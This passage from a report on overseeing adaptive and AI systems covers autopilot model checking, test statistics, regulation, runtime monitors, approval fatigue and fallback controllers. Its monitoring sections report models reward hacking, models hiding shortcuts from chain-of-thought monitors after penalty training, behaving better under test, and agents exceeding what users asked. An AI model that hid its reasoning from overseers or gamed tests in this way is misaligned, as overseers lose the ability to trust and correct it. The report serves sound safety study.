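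A captain who had to climb to 5,000 feet armed altitude capture, a function that makes the aircraft level off at the chosen altitude. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that flies the levelling-off curve and disarmed altitude capture, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climbing mode, with nothing armed to end the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

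Rushby described both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the states something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The autopilot had one of four pitch modes, and its capture function was either armed or not. The mental model had only two states, because the pilot either expected the aircraft to level off at the chosen altitude or did not. Together, these give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Six events could change the combination: four actions by the pilot, the aircraft getting near the chosen altitude, and the aircraft reaching it.

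A program then tried every event in every state it could reach. After each event, it checked whether the pilot's expectation about the aircraft levelling off matched what the autopilot was going to do. It found a mismatch in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Autopilot will level off | Pilot expects it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
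| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Climb | No | No | Yes |

This is the incident from the simulator. Leveson and Palmer had already analysed it by hand and suggested a repair. Rushby made their changes to his model and ran the search again. It found a new surprise, in which a pilot who told the autopilot to hold the current altitude would disarm the capture function without expecting to. He undid part of the repair, and the search found another surprise, in which pressing the capture button a second time would no longer cancel the levelling-off once it had begun. After one more change, the search found no mismatch in any reachable state.

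Rushby also used the method to test a display. He added an event in which the pilot misremembers whether capture is armed, and this produced mismatches in many places. He then added a cockpit light that showed whether capture was armed and had the pilot look at it before every action. The pilot's expectation was then correct after every action.

Rushby knew about the incident before writing the mental model, so finding it again proves little. The surprise in the repaired design is better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer had not reported it. Rushby also had to use a plausible mental model, because nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly, and he did not know whether his simplified autopilot matched the real one. But the program covers all the possible sequences in a simplified form, while a test pilot can fly only a small fraction of them. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined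 model checking with simulated pilots and automation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

### Why the search does not work on large learned models

Rushby describes searching tens of millions of states as routine. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

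Designers can sometimes analyse a system even if it has too many possible states to list. Rushby replaced all of an aircraft's possible altitudes with two events, getting near the target altitude and reaching it. This worked because the autopilot's mode changes follow written rules that depend only on those events. Nobody wrote the rules that a large learned model follows, so nobody knows which details are safe to leave out. In tentative results on Fable 5.2, a single line in the prompt changed how often the model took shortcuts.

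A simplified model must also allow everything the real system can do. Otherwise, a search that finds no failures in the model doesn't show that the real system has none. For a large language model, the only simplification certain to meet this condition is one that can produce any output at any time. A search of such a model will always find a failure if the operator requires honest or sensible output.

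That crude simplification still helps designers check the software around the model. A designer can assume that the agent may request any command, then search the permission system for a sequence that deletes something without the operator's approval. Such a search could have found the gaps that Yan describes in Gemini CLI's blocking rules and in how one Claude Code user's safety rules were loaded, if the designer's description of the software included the routes that the agents took.

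The same division applies to adaptive controllers, which have continuously varying parameters but few modes. A search of a model of the X-15's MH-96 would quickly reach a state in which the aircraft is above the atmosphere with its reaction controls off, provided someone had thought to include noise that could lower the gain at any moment.

### What clean test runs prove

Designers of large learned models therefore rely mainly on testing. Suppose that a system fails at random in a share p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is

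(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For large n, this gives the bound already applied to Waymo's miles,

p = 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A service that handles 100,000 runs a day would then have 30 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the designer would need 300,000 clean runs. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n.

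The formula is also valid only if the runs are independent. If an agent passed all of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios five times each, it would have 125 clean runs and a bound of 2.4 per cent. But an agent that passes a scenario once will often pass it again for the same reason. If the repeats add no new information, n is 25 and the bound is 12 per cent.

The test runs must also resemble real use, which they don't if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Someone must also notice every failure. The agent that chose an overpriced database would have passed most tests, because the failure became visible only when the bill arrived six months later.

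Adaptation adds a difficulty, because the bound applies only to the version tested. Once the system retunes itself or its surroundings change, n goes back to zero, unless the designer has some other reason to think the change did no harm. Suppose a tool retrains itself every night and does 10,000 runs a day. Even if no version ever fails, the current one has at most 10,000 runs of its own, so direct evidence can never show that it fails less than 3 times in 10,000.

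### Staged release

Because no practical test can rule out rare failures, designers often release a system to a few users first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. For example, if the service with 100,000 runs a day sends 1 per cent of them to a new version, that version will do 10,000 runs in ten days. If it fails 3 times in 10,000 runs, users can expect three failures in that time, compared with 300 if the company had released it to everyone.

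The first stage works less well for rarer failures. If the new version fails once in 100,000 runs, ten days have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. The company will then probably widen the release and have one failure a day. Staged release therefore reduces the harm from common failures, but a rare and disastrous one needs another protection, such as a limit on what the system can do.

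A stage also has to last long enough for failures to appear. A ten-day stage would not have exposed the database bill, and an adaptive controller's estimates can drift for days before a burst. The early users may also be unusual. A taxi company that starts on quiet city streets learns little about closed lanes on a freeway.

Some companies first run the new version alongside the old one and only record what it would have done, which avoids any risk to users. This works for a program that sorts texts, but less well for a controller, because the new version never has to deal with the results of its own actions, and learning controllers tend to go wrong when they do.

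Finally, someone has to be able to reverse a release. Waymo could move its cars from freeways back to city streets because it kept control of where they drove. Carlucci and colleagues looked for the authority to reverse a release in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They found a named role that could expand a model's use inside the company, but none that could reduce it. The companies may have such a role and not have disclosed it.

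### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators face the same problem as testers, since they approve a system on evidence about one version. Requiring a new approval for every change would give manufacturers a reason to delay improvements, but if changes never needed approval, the original evidence would soon have little bearing on the system in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes each intended change, how it will be developed and tested, and its risks. For example, the maker of a tool that marks polyps during a colonoscopy might plan to retrain it for a new type of camera and set a minimum detection rate.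 The maker can then make that change without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

This deals fairly well with test results going out of date, because each planned change comes with its own test. It doesn't help with unplanned changes, and a change that passes its test can still have side effects that the test doesn't measure.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning is more restrictive, covering only models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. A fixed model's test results remain valid as long as its surroundings stay the same, but the model can't adjust to a damaged wing or a worn actuator.

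The EU's AI Act allows systems to learn in operation under certain conditions. Its definition of an AI system covers those that may adapt after deployment. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. A controller for one company's server room would probably not count as high-risk, but the Act's introductory recitals mention fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as a possible safety component.

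The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. This wording suits a program that ranks job applicants and later learns from the records of the people it recommended. It applies less naturally to a controller whose estimates drift because the temperature never changes, although the Act's general duties on accuracy and robustness could cover this drift.

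The Act treats later changes similarly to the FDA. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not require a new assessment, even if the system makes them itself by learning. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a company using someone else's system takes on a provider's obligations if it substantially modifies the system or puts it to a high-risk use.

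Providers must also design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address several of the problems that Bainbridge described, but a company could formally meet them by appointing someone who never practises. A stop button would not have saved the servers, because the room would still have needed cooling after the controller was switched off.

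None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay did not change the duties on risk management and human oversight. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only postponed the problem, because it kept demands on high-risk systems that she considers excessive.

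The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers still have no official standard for how much testing a planned change needs or how quickly a person must be able to stop a system.

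## What can monitoring catch while the system runs?

Tests before release describe one version of a system, so someone also has to watch an adaptive system while it runs. Watching prevents harm only if

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(intervene) < t(harm).

The times on the left are how long people or machines take to notice a problem, find its cause and correct it. The time on the right runs from the start of the problem to the harm. In the server room, the technician gets an alarm the moment the cooling unit stops, but needs seven minutes to start the spare. At 27 degrees the servers have only five minutes before they are harmed, so a better alarm would not prevent the harm. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite a definition of meaningful human control with the same condition, that people must be able to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes".

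### How much time is there?

Williams and Yampolskiy list four factors that determine whether a person is likely to step in soon enough: the delay between the system's output and its effect, how much of the system's state the operator can observe, how much human attention the system gets, and how easily people can correct a problem. Analysts record the delay only roughly, as seconds, minutes or hours. They score observability and correctability from 0 to 5, and record attention as hours of watching per day or as the interval between checks.

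The table applies this scheme to two invented cases: the reactor whose intake filter is clogging with silt, and a share-trading program that has started to act on a wrong price.

| Factor | Reactor | Trading program |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours | Seconds |
| Observability | 3: pressure and temperature are on display, but silt is not | 2: a log lists every order, but not the reason for it |
| Attention | A check every ten minutes | Constant, but on daily totals |
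| Correctability | 4: there is a spare filter | 2: stopping the program does not undo its trades |

Suppose the cooling valve will be fully open six hours after the silt arrives. If the operator takes 100 minutes to notice the change, 40 to suspect the filter and 20 to switch to the spare, more than three hours remain. The trading program, by contrast, loses $2,000 a second. If a trader takes 20 seconds to notice, 60 to find the cause and 10 to stop the program, the loss reaches $180,000. An automatic rule that stops trading after a loss of $10,000 acts within five seconds.

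The trader could also stop the program first and look for the cause afterwards, which would cut the loss to $60,000. The time budget doesn't need to include diagnosis when some action is safe whatever the cause. The reactor operator has no such action, because switching off the controller would leave the reactor without cooling.

Williams and Yampolskiy contrast share trading with an assembly line, where at least a few seconds pass between steps and an operator can see something going wrong. They recommend adding an oversight component or a monitoring procedure when the delay is very short and observability or attention is poor. One of their cases is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which users manipulated into producing hate speech. Tay posted within seconds, and its engineers could not read every message. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that a person should have checked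 each message before it went out. No harm could then begin until the check was over, but checking every message would take a great deal of human attention.

### What each signal misses

The simplest monitor compares each output with a fixed limit, as the trading rule does. It is fast and doesn't require knowing what went wrong, but it misses harm that occurs within the limit. The server-room controller never exceeded its limit of 27 degrees, and the coding agent that chose an overpriced database ran only permitted commands. A spending limit would have caught the database choice, but no one had set one.

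Slow changes in the inputs can also stay within every limit. Statisticians have a standard test for them, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until chance no longer explains them well. Suppose the water pressure behind the reactor's filter normally averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 2, and the plant records it every ten minutes. After each reading x, the test updates a running sum:

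S = max(0, previous S + (100 − x) − 1).

The term 100 − x is the shortfall in pressure. Subtracting 1 each time makes the sum S shrink while the pressure is normal. S can't go below zero, so a run of high readings can't hide a later fall. The alarm sounds when S passes 10.

| Reading x | 99 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum S | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

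The eighth reading sets off the alarm, although none of the eight is remarkable by itself. If the average pressure drops to 98 and stays there, the test needs about ten readings to detect it, or 100 minutes. An alarm on any single reading below 94 would need about 44 readings, more than seven hours, and would give slightly more false alarms. Without any real change, the CUSUM test gives a false alarm about every six days. Raising its threshold from 10 to 16 stretches that to about four months and delays detection by only an hour. (These figures assume that the random variation is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next.)

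A drift test shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. It can also miss gradual change if the monitor itself adapts. For example, if software recalculates the normal pressure every day from recent readings, a filter that clogs slowly enough will always look normal. More instruments may help with the diagnosis, but Williams and Yampolskiy point out that two pressure gauges that disagreed added to the confusion during the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

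The system's own uncertainty is another possible signal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model sorted an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that software could apply a user's rules to them. In a simulation in which the user forbade one category at a time, the model failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4 per cent that it shouldn't have. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11 per cent and raised the needless interruptions to 7 per cent. The model made most of its mistakes with high confidence, and only three of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

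Asking the model again revealed more. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them varying labels for what they did, while its labels for ten clear tools never changed. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but checking for it takes more computing and won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

An adaptive controller's parameters can give earlier warning than its output, because they drift before a burst while the output stays steady. A display of the parameters would warn an operator who knew which values were dangerous. Such a display might also have warned Major Adams that the X-15's gain had fallen.

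A neural network has far too many parameters to monitor individually, so researchers train probes, small programs that look for a particular pattern in the network's internal activity. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a report from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. Such probes could catch a shortcut that looks like honest work from the outside. But researchers build them from examples they already recognise as hacking, so they may miss new kinds.

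Logs of an agent's actions are easier to read, but a logged command may not show what the command did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine even though the program can contain any instructions. In 31 of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files that the paper examines, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. A monitor that reads the same commands has the same difficulty unless it also records which files changed. Logs also help only if someone reads them soon enough, which OpenAI did not do with its agent's cryptocurrency payment.

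### Monitoring written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can look for a plan to cheat before the cheating happens. In the OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring*, a second language model read the reasoning of the company's o3-mini model during programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at finding reward hacking than watching only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be a weaker model than the one it watched.

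However, written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) makes this point. The record can also become less complete if developers train on it. OpenAI's researchers found that a small amount of training to avoid what the monitor flags could improve an agent, but a model trained this way can also learn to leave out the words that would reveal its misbehavior.

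Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26 per cent more common during the run. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.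 The finding comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

Written reasoning still has some use for monitoring, because the model mentioned 64 per cent of its shortcuts even at the end of the run. But that is the most a monitor relying on such mentions could have caught, down from 89 per cent at the start, and the reasoning itself would not have revealed the decline. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

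Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

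pc ÷ [pc + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. When p is tiny, f matters much more than c. A perfect catch rate would add a single true alarm to the 99. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut f from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

One person would need 21 eight-hour days to check the 10,098 alarms at a minute each. A second monitor could check them first. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would pass on 98 true alarms and 100 false ones, which a person could review in an afternoon. But two language models may well make the same mistakes on the same commands, in which case the second would remove few of the false alarms.

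The software could also block every flagged action without asking anyone. This would stop one harmless action in 100, which may be acceptable for an agent that can try another approach. It would be dangerous for a system such as a reactor's cooling, where an unnecessary stop can cause harm.

### People who watch reliable machines

Many operators of AI agents rely on people as the main monitor. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation and 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In another comparison in the paper, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per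 cent of the other's.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), is the classic demonstration that people monitor reliable machines poorly. As in the later experiment on periods of manual work, participants did other tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability detected far fewer of the system's failures than those with varying reliability. When watching the engines was their only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions. So participants could see the failures, but they turned their attention to the other tasks once the automation seemed dependable.

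Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a modern version with 36 people and a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it failed the automatic checks, and in some it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants dealt with only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

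A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants found 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the 1993 finding that people stayed alert when reliability varied. Planting harmless test faults might have a similar effect, although operators would need to encounter them often.

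It would also be hard for a machine to detect when a person has stopped checking properly. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish participants who found a fault from those who missed it, and eye movements were an unreliable indicator. People who found the fault spent nearly twice as long on the task, and more of that time without typing. An adaptive tool that treated frequent typing as a sign of attention could therefore rate people who missed the fault as more attentive than those who found it.

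Approving actions one at a time gives people more chances to intervene, but they can tire and pay less attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts.

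A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The share that people stopped fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to justify switching its customers to automatic review, so it would be valuable for someone independent to repeat the test. The classifier's false-alarm rate matters as much as its catch rate, for the reasons above.

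In Yan's experiment, people who got fewer approval requests did not make more careful decisions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of the seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport about a flight. Without that action the figure is 32 per cent, and about a third of participants let the assistant read private messages it did not need. A second group got only ten requests because a model approved the other actions for them, and this group allowed 46 per cent of the seven. A third group wrote rules in advance, which cut the requests to about 11 each. But 81 per cent of their rules told the assistant to ask each time, and they then approved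 two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Participants in every group felt well in control.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Someone whose own messages are at stake may check more carefully than a paid participant in a simulation. But an 11-minute session can't show how people check after months of approving harmless requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

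Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger. Still, people seem to read plans before deciding on them, so an operator with an hour for oversight may get more from reviewing plans and irreversible actions than from approving hundreds of routine commands.

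## How can operators regain control?

An operator who notices a problem in time must still choose among five main responses, and each leaves a different problem to deal with.

| Action | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Stop the system | A process that nothing controls, and perhaps some half-finished work |
| Take over by hand | An operator who must run the process, possibly out of practice |
| Switch to a fallback controller | A process that is safe but runs less well |
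| Freeze adaptation | A controller that keeps whatever parameters it had at that moment |
| Undo what the system did | The earlier saved state, plus any effects the system had elsewhere |

### Stopping

Stopping works when the process is safe at rest. A car can park and a coding agent can sit idle, but an airliner has to keep moving to stay in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes alternatives to stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Circling still needs a working controller, so the operators of an aircraft can't switch everything off.

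Even when stopping is safe, the operator needs to know what has stopped. In one episode that Yan reconstructed, a Codex user stopped a stalled step that was condensing a long conversation, and the next message restarted the step. In another, one component reported an error although a second had already completed the change. The error led to a retry, which duplicated the work.

Yan therefore proposes that agents confirm a stop with a lasting change of state, distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones, and mark retries so that they can't repeat work. A recurring task should show how many times it has run and when it will stop. Yan has not yet tested whether these changes help.

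### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller is a simpler, well-understood controller that takes over when the main one nears a safety limit. A monitor lets the main controller act only while the fallback could still keep the system safe. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture.

The monitor has to act before recovery becomes impossible, which can happen before the system breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor must therefore be able to identify recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines these as the states from which the fallback, if it took over, would keep the system within its limits from then on.

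For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback might simply brake. The distance it needs is

d = v² ÷ 2a + vt,

where v is the speed, a is the braking rate and t is the delay before the brakes act. At 20 metres a second, with braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop. A half-second delay adds 10, so the monitor must switch at least 50 metres before the obstacle. If it checks every tenth of a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch at the last check before the 50-metre point.

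This guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so designers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change that controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This makes the method attractive for systems that keep learning, because each change makes earlier test results out of date but doesn't affect the braking distance.

The guarantee depends on the rest of the system working correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If an operating system crash also stops the monitor or fallback, the protection is lost. The monitor's model must also be accurate. If a wet road limits braking to 2.5 m/s², a vehicle that switches to the fallback 50 metres from an obstacle will hit it at about 14 m/s.

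Engineers don't always have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The system stores a plan that has already passed a safety check, such as a complete path to a standstill, and follows it if the fallback later produces a bad plan. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

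### The cost of switching too early

A designer worried about wet roads could set the monitor to assume wet-road braking at all times. The vehicle would then switch 90 metres before an obstacle. Where visibility is only 70 metres, this setting would limit the vehicle to 17.5 metres a second, compared with about 24 if the monitor assumed dry-road braking. Operators who lose that much speed on every dry day may well turn the monitor off.

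Switching back to the main controller is also difficult. As the vehicle brakes, its stopping distance shrinks, so a simple monitor returns control to the main controller, which speeds up until the fallback brakes again. Designers can prevent this cycle by making the fallback keep control until the system meets a separate release condition, much like the two thresholds in the harbour tool. Another method changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires, which is smoother but generally needs more computing.

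Researchers are still trying to reduce unnecessary switches. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between the monitor's computing time and how cautiously it switches. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the fallback passes limited information to the main controller so that the monitor has to step in less often.

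Some aircraft already use fallbacks. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system protects against a pilot's mistakes or incapacity. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

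The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over and pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash. The timing mattered because pilots could switch the system off, and one said that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

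The F-16 system guards against a human pilot's failures, so it is only indirect evidence about adaptive controllers. But the monitor's task is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving. The method is harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody has an equation, like the short one for braking distance, that calculates how close a coding agent is to ruining a project.

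### Taking over by hand

Most experiments on manual takeover involve cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then prompt the driver to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the prompt and the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

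The largest cited analysis covers 520 sets of results from 129 studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 20 metres a second, a car travels 54 metres in 2.72 seconds, so the vehicle in the braking example would hit the obstacle before an average driver touched the brake.

Some drivers can take much longer than average to regain control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) warns that studies report mean times, whereas collisions happen to the outliers. A designer who allows only slightly more than the average time may leave the slowest drivers too little time to take over.

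Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), also found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment, and when the request was a sound or vibration. Drivers holding a device or doing another visual task were slower. Age had no consistent effect. Heavy traffic can slow drivers too. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic.

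Drivers tend to overreact when they have too little time to take control, but if the request comes too early, they may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. The warning itself would then be adaptive, so its errors would be most dangerous for drivers who were slower than predicted.

A driver may take over quickly but badly, so researchers also measure how the car moves afterwards. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) uses the sharpest steering, the hardest acceleration and braking, and the shortest time to collision to assess takeovers. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives four seconds.

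Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads, in cars whose drivers were supposed to supervise the automation throughout. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

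The result shows that danger can keep growing for a second or so after the driver has control, so emergency braking should stay available during that time. It doesn't prove that taking over made the situation worse. The gap was already closing and would have kept closing until the driver or the car braked hard enough. The drivers also chose when to take over, often because they disliked what the car was doing.

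Operators' skill also affects takeovers, and some skills last longer than others. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model aircraft level and returned one or two years later. They did worse in their first 15 minutes back than at the end of their training. De Winter and colleagues also cite research that found people generally retain such continuous tracking skills well but forget step-by-step procedures more easily. Operators may therefore need to practise the takeover procedure more often than the steering.

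In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg point out that the operator taking over has to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it. Taking over can therefore take longer than doing the task without automation. They propose that the automation consult the operator early, with one specific question, instead of handing over the whole task. In their example, two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Turning one of them right is the most efficient solution, but it would bring that aircraft close to another controller's airspace. The system presents the choice while there is still time to turn. Nylin and colleagues demonstrated the idea only on a scripted scenario, and it requires automation that can detect when it is about to reach its limits.

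### Freezing adaptation

An operator can also stop a controller from adapting but leave it running. This worked in the vibrating-beam experiment, where the parameters were already good. But in an emergency, the parameters may be causing the problem.

In the heated house, for example, the thermostat recovers from an estimate of −0.1 for the heater's strength only because it keeps adapting while the temperature swings. If the operator freezes the parameters as soon as the swing starts, the controller keeps the wrong estimate and pushes the temperature further from the target until the heater reaches its limits. Freezing the X-15's gain at the top of its climb could have left the aircraft with a gain suited to thin air as it descended into denser air.

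A better option is to restore an older set of parameters at the same time. Choosing that set is difficult because the house's temperature stays steady on a quiet day even if the estimate is −0.1. The designer should save parameters only after the controller has used them to handle a disturbance, such as an open door. Even these parameters will be wrong if the process has since changed. An aircraft that has lost part of a wing needs new settings, and the old ones may make it unflyable. In that case, a fallback controller that tolerates a wide range of conditions is safer than freezing or restoring parameters.

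### Undoing what the system did

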